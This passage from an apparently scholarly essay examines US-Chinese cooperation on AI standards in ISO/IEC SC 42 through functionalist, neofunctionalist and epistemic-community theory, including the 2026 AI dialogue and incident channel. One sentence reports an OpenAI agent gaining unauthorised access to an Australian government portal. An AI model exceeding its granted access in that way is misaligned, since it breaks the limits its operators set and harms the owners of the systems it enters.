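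Beijing influences the international work more through money. Rühlig reports that in 2022 one district of the capital offered up to 30,000 yuan for a contribution to an international standard, and that rewards elsewhere in China reached a million yuan. Such payments encourage companies to split one good proposal into several thin ones, although local governments cap the total. The payments may help explain the weak Chinese proposals that American standards professionals described to Sheehan and Feldgoise. An engineer may submit such a proposal because her employer wants the money, not because of a political order.

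Governments can also direct experts through their employers. According to Rühlig's figures, private companies employed 28% of all the standards experts registered in China, and state-owned companies 25%. Most of the rest worked for research institutes, universities, government agencies and similar bodies. These figures cover every field, so the shares in AI may well be different.

The clearest case of Chinese coordination comes from mobile telephony. In 2013 the Chinese government set up a group in which ministries, researchers and companies prepared together for international work on 5G. Rühlig doesn't think the state dictated their priorities, but the group made it easier for them to agree beforehand. He also quotes a Chinese academic on a meeting in Reno, Nevada, where almost all the Chinese companies supported a coding method led by Huawei. The academic attributed this to nationalism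 and called the coordination tacit. If that is right, a government may not need to give orders for its experts to vote together.

### The claim that China leads 78 AI standards

On 24 November 2026 Sun Wei, an official at China's State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees SAC, gave the figure of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua, the regulator "led" only 29 of these, which are general standards on subjects such as data governance, security and how people interact with computers. For the other 49, it "coordinated" 15 technical bodies working on particular sectors, such as manufacturing and smart cities.

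Sun didn't define "led". The usual Chinese expression, 牵头研制, means roughly "take the lead in developing". It could mean that China proposed a standard, supplied the project leader or edited the text. Sun also didn't separate published standards from drafts, or name the organisations where China was working.

The 29 general standards almost certainly include drafts and work outside SC 42. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026) counts 82 SC 42 standards published or in development in November 2025. If all 29 belonged to SC 42, China would have led more than a third of its programme. That is hard to reconcile with how few Chinese editors SC 42 reappointed at its 2024 plenary in Versailles.

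Leading a project gives China much less control than the word "leading" suggests. In ISO, a draft with a Chinese editor needs the same two-thirds majority as any other. The regulator announced a guideline on the risks of generative AI, developed with several other countries, and called it the world's first international standards proposal on governing such systems, but a proposal can still fail.

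The claim does show how the Chinese government regards the work. ISO's experts are supposed to act in a personal capacity, but a Chinese engineer who edits a standard adds one to a national total that officials announce at a press conference. She may still edit it impartially, but her superiors have reason to care more about the number of standards than about their use, and to keep China in the committees where it can add to the total.

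### Procurement and the choice of forum

A government can also make a standard less valuable by refusing to buy from a rival country's companies. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, according to the Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). DeepSeek could comply with every standard SC 42 has published and still be unable to sell to these agencies. China's requirement to respect socialist values can have a similar effect on American products.

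Private business is still much more open. The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper with an interest in emphasising cooperation, reports that Amazon sells access to a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. It also reports that in October 2026 Qualcomm and Huawei agreed to let each other use patents in 5G, computing, AI and networking. That month an open-source foundation for AI agents accepted projects from OpenAI and Alibaba. The projects do different jobs, so this isn't an example of Americans and Chinese writing a protocol together. But companies with such dealings have good commercial reasons to want common standards, regardless of what their governments buy.

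The two governments also choose which standards bodies to work through. Beijing's 2025 action plan supports talks between national standards bodies and work through ITU, ISO and IEC, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). In practice, China has the most influence in ITU. Its companies and institutions made 29% of all contributions to ITU's standards groups in 2012 and 54% in 2021, by Rühlig's figures.

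If one organisation turns a proposal down, a government can try another. Chinese participants proposed a new internet protocol to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's main technical standards. When it was rejected, they took it to ITU, where it also failed, and parts of it later appeared at a European telecoms body. China can also spread its standards without committees, as it has done by lending money for railways abroad on condition that the builders use Chinese standards. Free AI models could spread Chinese methods without any such condition, because developers tend to build on what they already use.

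The US government also has ways to bypass the committees. In a passage reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the White House wrote, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." This describes standards set by market success, which don't need a committee vote. The administration has nevertheless stayed in ITU while leaving UNESCO again. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* suggests that the administration sees ITU as an important place to compete with China, since ITU's groups have published more than 150 standards related to AI.

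After the US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in 2024, Zhu expected new arrangements between them to reduce the influence of ISO and IEC. Countries have so far kept joining SC 42, but they may be taking their most important proposals elsewhere.

### Do governments leave SC 42 alone because it is unimportant?

A sceptic could argue that SC 42's work has gone on undisturbed because the committee is unimportant. Its standards are voluntary, and the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought that few organisations adopted them, so governments would have little reason to interfere. On this view, governments would interfere as soon as a standard began to matter.

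The European Union provides a partial test, because its AI Act of 2024 gives some standards legal effect. The law sets general requirements, such as good data and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems, and two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, supply the details. Once the European Commission has approved one of their standards and cited it in the EU's official journal, the authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show in some other way that it complies.

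Hennessy and Mügge used more than fifty documents and ten off-the-record interviews to study how the Commission handled this. The Commission sent officials to follow the drafting and said it was involved "much more than usual". It also decided to assess the finished standards itself, although it normally leaves most of that work to outside consultants.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave six badly delayed drafts to a small drafting group and suspended their normal consensus process for them. National bodies in Europe and the United States expressed concern. Hennessy and Mügge don't establish whether the Commission pressed for this, but they would regard it as exceptional interference if it had.

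Some of the European dissatisfaction was with SC 42's own work. Two members of the European committee told Hennessy and Mügge that its experts had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act. The standard covers how an organisation is run and deals mainly with risks to that organisation, whereas the Act regulates products and is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission has little power to change this in SC 42, where it can take part but has no vote. The same two members said that Commission officials had nevertheless intervened in both committees when drafts conflicted with the Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this claim cautiously because so few people could confirm it.

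This supports the sceptic, but legal effect can't be the whole explanation. European standards for toys and machinery have had a similar legal status since the 1980s, usually with much less involvement from the Commission. AI standards also deal with discrimination and other questions of rights, which the Commission gave as a reason for its closer involvement. The EU was also worried about the influence of multinationals and foreign interests, so in 2022, before the Act became law, it gave national standards bodies the deciding votes on standards the Commission requests. The European case suggests that a government seeks control when a standard has legal force and its content is politically disputed.

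5G is a harder case for the sceptic. The standards involved valuable patents and networks that Washington considered vital to security, yet the US government intervened to keep American engineers on the committees by making it easier for them to work alongside Huawei. High stakes can evidently bring more government involvement without ending cooperation.

SC 42 would face a real test if a government gave legal force to one of the committee's standards on a disputed subject, such as what to look for when evaluating the safety of generative AI.

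### How far the committees' rules resist political pressure

Defenders of standards bodies argue that industry leadership and consensus have limited manipulation even where governments tried hard. Rühlig offers much evidence for this, though he worries about China's state-centred approach. Like Sheehan and Feldgoise, he found that committees rejected weak Chinese proposals and that China led fewer committees than its attendance might suggest. By May 2023 China took part in more ISO and IEC committees than any other country, but it held 92 secretariats, while Germany held 169. He also points out that coordinated voting works better in organisations that don't give each country one vote, so SC 42's rules offer some protection against it.

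Governments also have a practical reason not to force through a bad standard, since they would gain little if companies elsewhere refused to use it. A Commission policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that people win in standards work through knowledge and better arguments, not political pressure. Officials have an obvious interest in saying this, but it fits what happened to China's proposed internet protocol.

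Leadership posts may still give a country some advantage. Rühlig cites research which found that in 2019 and 2020 half of the standards published by working groups with a Chinese secretariat had China's backing, compared with about a quarter overall. This might be due to favouritism, or China might seek secretariats in fields where its companies have the most to propose.

Consensus rules have little effect on decisions that governments make outside the committee. They can stop a text that has little support, but they couldn't have protected Huawei's engineers from American export law in 2019. They also can't make a government send its best people or keep it from taking a proposal elsewhere. A standards body may set its own consensus rules aside when a law depends on the standard, as CEN and CENELEC did in 2025.

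## Neofunctionalism: whether technical cooperation spreads to politics

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. By then American and Chinese engineers had been writing AI standards together for eight years. If technical cooperation improves relations between governments, the engineers' work might have helped bring about the agreement. Ernst Haas's neofunctionalism is the most detailed account of how that could happen.

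Like Mitrany, Haas thought that cooperation on practical tasks could eventually change politics between states, but he didn't think technical need was enough to bring this about. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, explain that he made Mitrany's rule by experts more political. In his version, groups within each country compete and make deals, and officials of the international body look for solutions that reconcile them. Steelmakers, unions and parties support a common institution when they calculate that they will gain from it. Haas expected cooperation to grow out of such interests and didn't assume altruism, so he would have had no objection to SC 42's experts working for companies.

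### From coal and steel to a common market

Haas developed his ideas by studying the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded by treaty in 1951. Jean Monnet, the French planner behind it, wanted to end the danger of war between France and Germany. He chose coal and steel because any future war would require them. Ruggie and colleagues point out another advantage, which was that both industries were in decline. Governments faced painful adjustments and could hope that a joint body would reduce the cost. (AI is the opposite case, since both governments expect large gains from being ahead.)

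The treaty set up a High Authority, with Monnet as its first president. The Authority could tax coal and steel production, fine companies and make decisions that bound the member states.

The six governments in the common market for coal had abolished their coal tariffs, but railway charges had a similar effect. When a load of coal crossed a border, the railways charged for it as if a new journey had begun there, so foreign coal cost more to move than domestic coal over the same distance. Cooperation on coal led the governments into transport policy in 1955, when they agreed on through-rates for the whole journey.

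Haas thought that such problems create an opportunity that somebody has to act on. Companies and unions that benefit from the common market organise across borders and press their governments to extend it. The joint body's officials want more to do, so they draw up proposals and look for allies. Governments repeatedly face these pressures, and they often settle disputes with one another by giving the joint body more tasks and authority. Over time people come to expect more from the new institutions and less from their national ones, and economic integration leads to political integration.

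The German Social Democrats went through part of this process. They voted against the Coal and Steel Community in 1952 and for the much broader European Economic Community in 1957. They were still German and socialist, but they now saw common institutions as a way to get what they wanted.

Haas expected integration to be sporadic and full of conflict. Many later critics assumed he had predicted a smooth, automatic advance, a reading that Ruggie and colleagues reject. Haas never specified how long integration should take, so his theory, like Mitrany's, is hard to refute. The Economic Community began work less than six years after the High Authority did, but a neofunctionalist could still say that eight years is too short to judge SC 42.

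### Kinds of spillover

Later scholars distinguish three kinds of spillover by their cause. Suppose SC 42 publishes a standard for testing the safety of generative AI, and a Chinese laboratory certifies that a model has passed. American customers may still not accept the certificate.

- **Functional spillover** comes from the task itself. The common test is of little use unless each country recognises the other's laboratories, so there is now a practical reason for an agreement on laboratories.
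- **Political spillover** comes from interest groups. AI companies in both countries lobby for the agreement because they don't want to pay for every test twice, and they start taking their demands to the joint body as well as to their own governments.
- **Cultivated spillover** comes from the joint body's officials. They draft the agreement and put together a package that gives each government something it wants.

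Philippe Schmitter, a student of Haas, pointed out in 1970 that spillover was only one of several possible outcomes. He asked whether a joint body was dealing with more subjects or fewer, and whether its authority over them was growing or shrinking.

| Schmitter's term | Range of subjects | Authority of the joint body |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Wider | Greater |
| Spill-around | Wider | Unchanged |
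| Build-up | Unchanged | Greater |
| Retrenchment | Narrower | Greater |
| Muddle-about | Wider | Smaller |
| Spill-back | Narrower | Smaller |
| Encapsulation | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

SC 42's history looks most like spill-around. It has moved from vocabulary to data quality, auditing and the testing of generative AI, but it still publishes only voluntary documents. Even this label overstates its expansion, because Schmitter meant new areas of policy and all of SC 42's subjects are parts of AI. It would be spill-back if, for example, Washington and Beijing agreed to confine the committee to vocabulary and to let governments reject any definition they disliked.

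The growth in SC 42's membership doesn't count as spillover either. Ruggie and colleagues note that neofunctionalism deals with how an organization gains new tasks and greater authority, and doesn't explain why new members join.

### Haas's study of the ILO

Ernst Haas gave his fullest statement of neofunctionalism in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), according to Schmitter, Ruggie, Peter Haas and colleagues, who wrote the introduction to its 2008 reissue. Many scholars of Europe have overlooked the book because it is about the International Labour Organization.

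The ILO was a promising place to look for spillover outside Europe. It had a permanent secretariat and a practical task, and unions and employers voted alongside governments. If the theory held there, agreements on matters like working hours should have created demand for further agreements and gradually increased the organisation's authority. Haas coded more than forty years of ILO conventions to see whether this had happened. Ruggie and colleagues report that he found few of the consequences he had predicted.

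Haas concluded that cooperation at the world level differs from European integration, and he later studied it in other ways. He thought an international organisation was more likely to solve problems if its tasks were specific and separable from national power and status. This condition is a weaker form of the separability that Inis Claude had criticised in Mitrany's theory. Haas also thought that voluntary cooperation depends on conditions inside countries. Welfare has to matter more than national power, and groups have to be able to press for it where governments make decisions.

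The ILO result is discouraging for SC 42, because governments are free to ignore the texts of both bodies, and the ILO, unlike SC 42, gives organised interests their own votes. SC 42's one advantage is that companies can adopt an AI standard without government approval, whereas an ILO convention binds a country only if its government ratifies it. The standard could therefore spread through the market and create a lobby for further agreements before either government acted.

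### The empty chair and Haas's change of mind

In 1965 the European Commission, the executive of the Economic Community, attempted cultivated spillover. France wanted a settlement on money for farmers. The Commission, under its president Walter Hallstein, tied this to an independent income for the Community and more power over the budget for the European Parliament. President Charles de Gaulle wanted only the farm money, and he also opposed a planned move to more majority voting. From July 1965 France kept its ministers away from the Community's meetings, a boycott known as the "empty chair" crisis.

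The French returned after the Luxembourg compromise of January 1966. Under it, when a member said that very important interests were at stake, the others would try to reach a solution acceptable to everyone, and France insisted that discussion had to continue until they reached one. In practice this gave each government something close to a veto, so the Community lost some of its authority, though it kept its tasks.

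Stanley Hoffmann argued the same year that high politics resists integration. He thought packages like Hallstein's should fail on vital matters because a government can accept a loss on wine if it gains enough on steel, but won't accept a loss of national security in return for gains elsewhere. This view already had some support. In 1954 the French parliament had rejected the European Defence Community, a plan for a common army, although the Coal and Steel Community had been operating for two years.

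In 1971 and 1975, Haas called his own theory "obsolescent". Ruggie and colleagues attribute his loss of faith mainly to de Gaulle, and add that hardly any other scholar would defend a theory its founder had given up. European integration then recovered. The member states signed the Single European Act in 1986 to complete their common market, and in 1991 they agreed on a common currency.

Ruggie and his co-authors think the currency agreement supports Haas. German reunification had made other countries anxious to tie Germany to its neighbours, and they responded with more integration instead of returning to the old rivalry. But a realist could cite the same facts, since fear of a powerful neighbour was one of the main reasons for the agreement. The agreement supports the narrower point that governments which already share strong institutions may use them to deal with a new security problem,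 but the United States and China share no such institutions.

Haas later partly withdrew his verdict. He considered how to update and modify neofunctionalism in a new introduction to the 2004 reissue of *The Uniting of Europe*, which he finished only weeks before he died.

Ruggie and his colleagues doubted that spillover would continue much further in Europe. Officials and lobbyists can extend cooperation quietly while the public isn't interested. Once voters see that some people gain and others lose, politicians have to take positions, and quiet deals become much harder. SC 42 is obscure, but AI is already politically contentious, so the committee's members would have trouble extending their cooperation to anything important without being noticed.

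### Does SC 42 meet the theory's conditions?

Haas was sceptical about applying the European experience elsewhere, and wrote in 1961 that integration in other regions would follow impulses of their own. SC 42 isn't even a regional organisation, so a neofunctionalist might object to the comparison. But people who expect AI standards to bring the two governments together need a mechanism to explain how, and Haas's conditions are a reasonable test of whether his mechanism is available.

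SC 42 has no central authority like Monnet's. Nobody in the committee can tax or fine companies or bind governments. ISO and its members sell standards, so they do have an interest in growth, which may explain some of the enthusiasm for new projects. But selling more standards doesn't give them more power over Washington or Beijing. No official in Geneva can offer China a concession on chips in return for one on data.

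Interest groups are a less clear-cut case. American AI companies often lobby their government. China's state-directed system is far from the pluralism Haas had in mind, but he allowed that other political systems could have functional equivalents of it, and a company like Huawei has strong commercial interests of its own.

How companies take part is a bigger problem. European producers and unions formed Community-wide associations, so French and German steelmakers could lobby together. SC 42 organises companies by country. Google and Huawei may want the same clause, but each has to persuade a national body to vote for it.

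The two countries share a market in AI, but their governments are restricting it. The Global Times reports that Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft exhibited alongside Chinese companies at an internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, and that Microsoft offered a DeepSeek model to its cloud customers. Chips are much more restricted. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He said the Chinese had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own. Both governments therefore have policies that reduce the interdependence that spillover relies on.

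Haas's condition about welfare and power is the hardest to meet. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community had set aside their military rivalry for the time being, with American encouragement and out of a shared fear of the Soviet Union. The United States and China share no such protector or enemy, and both regard AI as a source of military strength.

The American exemption of standards work from export controls is the closest thing to spillover in the record. It fits Haas's theory better than Mitrany's, because self-interested companies pressed for it. It also affected a security policy, which is further than Hoffmann would have expected spillover to reach. But the American government acted alone, and the exemption protected existing cooperation without extending it to a new subject or giving a joint body any authority.

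### How the AI dialogue of 2026 came about

American and Chinese officials had held an earlier dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a similar difference in purpose, with Beijing seeing the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship and Washington seeing them as a way to manage risks from AI.

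The earlier round does have one possible link to standards. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was among the supporting agencies, and the institute that runs China's mirror committee for SC 42 belongs to that ministry. Ministry officials could have passed on what the standards experts knew, but nothing indicates whether they did.

Presidents Trump and Xi revived the subject in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to launch talks on AI between their governments (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side, but that the participants and agenda were not yet settled. In the meantime, a semi-official dialogue in Beijing in August also had AI on its programme, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*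 (2026).

It is unclear who first suggested the talks. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington did, because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. But the partnerships can't explain an agreement that the two presidents had made two months earlier. Chinese commentators also have an obvious reason to say that the Americans asked first.

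The origin of the incident channel is much clearer. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed it in New York on Sunday 20 September. He wanted each government to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security, and he argued for more openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters. Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded.

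In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned talks as devoted exclusively to AI. But China Daily's account of the New York meeting, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about economic and trade consultations and mentions AI again only in its last sentence.

According to an analysis from Fudan University, which cites Reuters, trade officials were in charge because their teams had built a regular and fairly stable channel over several rounds of negotiations, and the governments used it for AI too. This resembles the habits Haas expected negotiators to form after some success. If anything spilled over into the AI dialogue, it was trade diplomacy between senior politicians. Technical cooperation among engineers is a less likely source, since none of the four named negotiators came from standards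 work.

### What the two governments announced

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published an account of the results. Both accounts mention a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, but they differ in two details.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
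| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

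Standards don't appear in the White House's passage on the dialogue, in reports on the agenda, or in any of China's eight items, which include trade, Iran and the loan of two pandas. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) predicted that the presidents would discuss military risks, accusations that Chinese companies had copied American models, and chips. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the Americans also meant to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information on threats.

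SC 42 had useful material on at least one of these matters, a standard on AI terminology, yet the two governments published different names for the technology. They also left "incident", the most important word in the agreement, undefined. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the American fact sheet doesn't specify what would count as one. Standards committees exist partly to settle such definitions.

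Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, also opposed the sort of growth that neofunctionalists hope for. He supported the dialogue but insisted that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Haas expected governments to resist giving up control but sometimes to give it up anyway, so one statement doesn't refute him. It does mean that anyone trying to extend the dialogue's authority would face opposition from the start.

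### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) had reported that officials were considering cooperation on AI as a possible outcome of the talks. The mood was friendly, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug.

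Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety. According to AsiaOne, Bessent mentioned other safeguards without listing them, so it is unclear how much the presidents settled. AsiaOne doesn't mention the dialogue's November exchange, and it is unclear whether it took place.

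If the military understanding holds, it is a problem for both Hoffmann and Haas. Hoffmann expected governments to guard their freedom of action most closely in military affairs, though a promise that no one can check limits that freedom only slightly. Haas expected cooperation to reach such matters late, after it had grown in easier areas. In this case, the presidents dealt with a military question directly while their officials were still disagreeing about chips. Biden and Xi had also dealt with a military question directly in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

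The better atmosphere didn't extend far into technology. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for US-Chinese coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal would test the improvement in relations. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

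### How much the lack of evidence proves

There is no evidence that SC 42 or its experts influenced any of these agreements. This does not prove that they had no influence, but it is a stronger reason to doubt a large effect than a small one.

A small effect might be an American standards expert briefing Bessent's staff on how to classify AI failures. Official summaries hardly ever mention briefings. If the estimated chance of such a briefing is 20% beforehand, and the public record would omit it 95% of the time, finding no mention lowers the estimate only to about 19%.

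A large effect should have left more traces. If the two governments had built their dialogue on the committee's work, the delegations would probably have included standards officials, the agenda would have covered standards, or the talks would have used definitions from SC 42's documents. Suppose there was only a 20% chance of finding none of these if the effect was large. Finding none would then lower an initial 20% estimate that the effect was large to about 5%. All these percentages are invented, but they show why the same lack of evidence can count strongly against a large role and only slightly against a small one.

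Some evidence also supports other causes. The incident channel came from the Treasury, and existing trade negotiations provided the people and the meetings. Fear of AI accidents may also have helped. ChinaTechNews lists several events from the summer of 2026, including an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. These events can't have caused the decision to talk, which the presidents agreed in May, but they may have made a channel for incidents more attractive.

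Years of work in SC 42 could still have given officials in both countries similar ideas about what can go wrong with AI, without anybody remembering where the ideas came from. To test this, researchers would need drafts of the agreements and interviews with the people who prepared them. Records showing that the negotiators had considered the committee's work and found it irrelevant, or had never come across it, would be evidence of no effect.

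The dialogue may need technical help in future. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the presidents' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up on decisions. NIST, for example, works on standards and tests advanced models. If Washington brought NIST staff into the dialogue and they proposed SC 42's definitions, that would be modest functional spillover. Influence could also run the other way if friendlier relations between the governments made the committee's work easier, as with the Soviet return to the ILO.

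### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Cooperation can also expand through new institutions. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its intended headquarters. Asia Times reports that China formed partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at the annual AI conference in Shanghai a year later. That number is only a rough sign of how much support the proposal might attract, because a country can partner with China without joining an international organisation.

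Founding a new body can be consistent with neofunctionalism. The European Economic Community was also new in 1958, but it had the same six members as the Coal and Steel Community, and companies and politicians with experience of the older body had argued for it. China's proposal, by contrast, came from a government, and the Trump administration's hostility to global governance of AI makes American membership unlikely. An organisation without the United States might bring China closer to many other countries, but it would do little for US-Chinese relations.

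The organisation may not replace SC 42 either. If it trained officials and shared computing power with poorer countries, it would be doing work that no standards committee does. It would become a substitute if China began to write AI standards there, or moved its experts and proposals out of ISO and IEC. So far China has kept working through both.

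## Epistemic communities: how shared expertise changes what states want

Ernst Haas's theory starts with groups that know what they want, whereas Peter Haas's starts with governments that don't know what they want because they don't understand the problem. Peter Haas's theory doesn't require a strong international authority or a lobby for further integration, so it could in principle apply to a body as weak as SC 42.

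### Four tests

In his introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members can come from different disciplines and needn't be natural scientists, but they must have four things in common. The scientists who wanted to protect the ozone layer are an example.

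- **Principled beliefs** are values that give the members a reason to act, such as the belief that governments ought to prevent lasting damage to the atmosphere.
- **Causal beliefs** concern how the problem arises. The ozone scientists believed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine that destroys ozone.
- **Standards of validity** are the members' own rules for deciding who is right, for example by comparing models of the atmosphere with measurements.
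- **A common policy enterprise** is the practical work they direct their knowledge to, which here meant getting governments to restrict the gases.

Haas used the first two tests to separate epistemic communities from other groups that try to influence policy.

| Group | Shared principles | Shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes |
| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No |
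| Discipline or profession | No | Yes |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No |

Economists as a whole are a profession because they share methods but want different things, whereas Keynesian economists could be an epistemic community. A government agency mainly protects its mission and budget, though members of an epistemic community may work inside one. In the international dispute over whaling, the industry's managers and the environmentalists were interest groups, while the biologists who studied whales formed an epistemic community.

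Haas also thought that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. This standard is demanding, and it is hard to check unless such findings appear.

Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 works from 54 disciplines that cited Haas's article, but found that hardly any used his four tests to identify a community. Most used the term loosely for any group of experts who advise on policy.

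### From uncertainty to policy

Haas's mechanism starts with leaders' uncertainty about how a physical or social process works and what would happen if they interfered with it. They are much less able to judge this than to guess what another government intends, which they often have to do and have rules of thumb for. A crisis may make them notice their ignorance. It can also disrupt ordinary political calculation, since leaders who don't understand a problem can't easily tell which policy would help them stay in power.

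Governments then turn to specialists, who supply facts and also interpret them, explaining what causes the problem, how it is connected with other problems, and who stands to gain or lose. A government may conclude from this that its interests are different from what it had supposed. The experts also narrow the choice of policies by ruling some out as unworkable. Haas thought that the knowledge a community agreed on was not necessarily true.

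In the last step, members of the community get posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats. Their view of the problem becomes part of how these bodies work and can outlast the crisis. Adler and Haas (1992) concluded in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* that a community's influence lasts mainly through the institutions it helps to create. Its ideas can also reach other countries through conferences, joint research or one government persuading another.

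Unlike Mitrany, Haas didn't rely on keeping technical work separate from politics. He noted that earlier studies had disappointed functionalists by finding that governments guarded their independence as closely in technical matters as in security.

Father and son later admitted in *Learning to Learn* (Haas and Haas 1995) that international organisations rarely learn in this way. More often the organisations "adapt", changing their routines without reconsidering what causes the problem. Haas and Haas also thought that an expert community's ideas need the support of a coalition of dominant states, which concedes much to Krasner's argument about power. Even with that support, they expected an international order based on such learning to be stable for perhaps a decade.

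### Cleaning up the Mediterranean

Peter Haas worked out much of the theory in a 1989 article, "Do Regimes Matter?", and a 1990 book, *Saving the Mediterranean*. In the early 1970s tar was washing up on Mediterranean beaches, and the coastal governments worried mainly about oil from ships. They knew little about the other pollutants in the water or their sources. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) brought officials and marine scientists together, and in 1975 the governments adopted a Mediterranean Action Plan. A convention followed in 1976, with one protocol on dumping from ships and aircraft and another on cooperation in oil-spill emergencies.

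More than 80 laboratories in 16 countries took part in the plan's research programme, Med Pol, and measured oil, metals, pesticides and bacteria by common methods. UNEP gave the poorer countries' laboratories equipment and training, so governments that distrusted French or Italian data could get measurements from their own scientists. The research shifted attention from ships to sources on land. Much of the pollution came from sewage, factories and farms, often by way of rivers.

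This made the problem politically harder. A ban on dumping at sea costs most governments little, but to clean up rivers and coasts they have to build sewage works and restrict their own industry. Algeria's leaders had seen pollution control as a threat to industrialisation. Nevertheless, in 1980 the coastal states agreed on a third protocol, which required them to eliminate discharges of the most dangerous substances, such as mercury, and to limit others. Algeria and Egypt both joined it in 1983.

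Haas attributed the change to ecologists in UNEP and in national governments. As their countries took part in the plan, these scientists became regular advisers or took posts in new environmental agencies, and then pressed for pollution controls at home. Comparing countries, he found that governments did more to control pollution where ecologists had gained these roles. This is better evidence of their influence than the treaty alone, because a government can sign a treaty for many reasons.

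Other causes may still have contributed. Many of these countries depended on tourists who wanted clean beaches, and France, which paid the largest share of the plan's costs, had its own reasons for wanting its neighbours to pollute less. Experts may also matter more in founding such a plan than in running it. Frantzi and Lovett, in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, treat how the plan operates as a separate question from how it began, one that needs its own test.

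Greece and Turkey took part in the plan together, as did Israel and several Arab states. Their scientists' work changed some national policies on pollution, but it didn't settle the disputes over Cyprus or Palestine.

### How arms control reached Moscow

Unlike the Mediterranean states, the United States and the Soviet Union were competing for control of the technology they discussed, which makes nuclear arms control the closest precedent for American and Chinese experts on AI. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traced the 1972 treaty on antiballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down other missiles, to the ideas of an American epistemic community.

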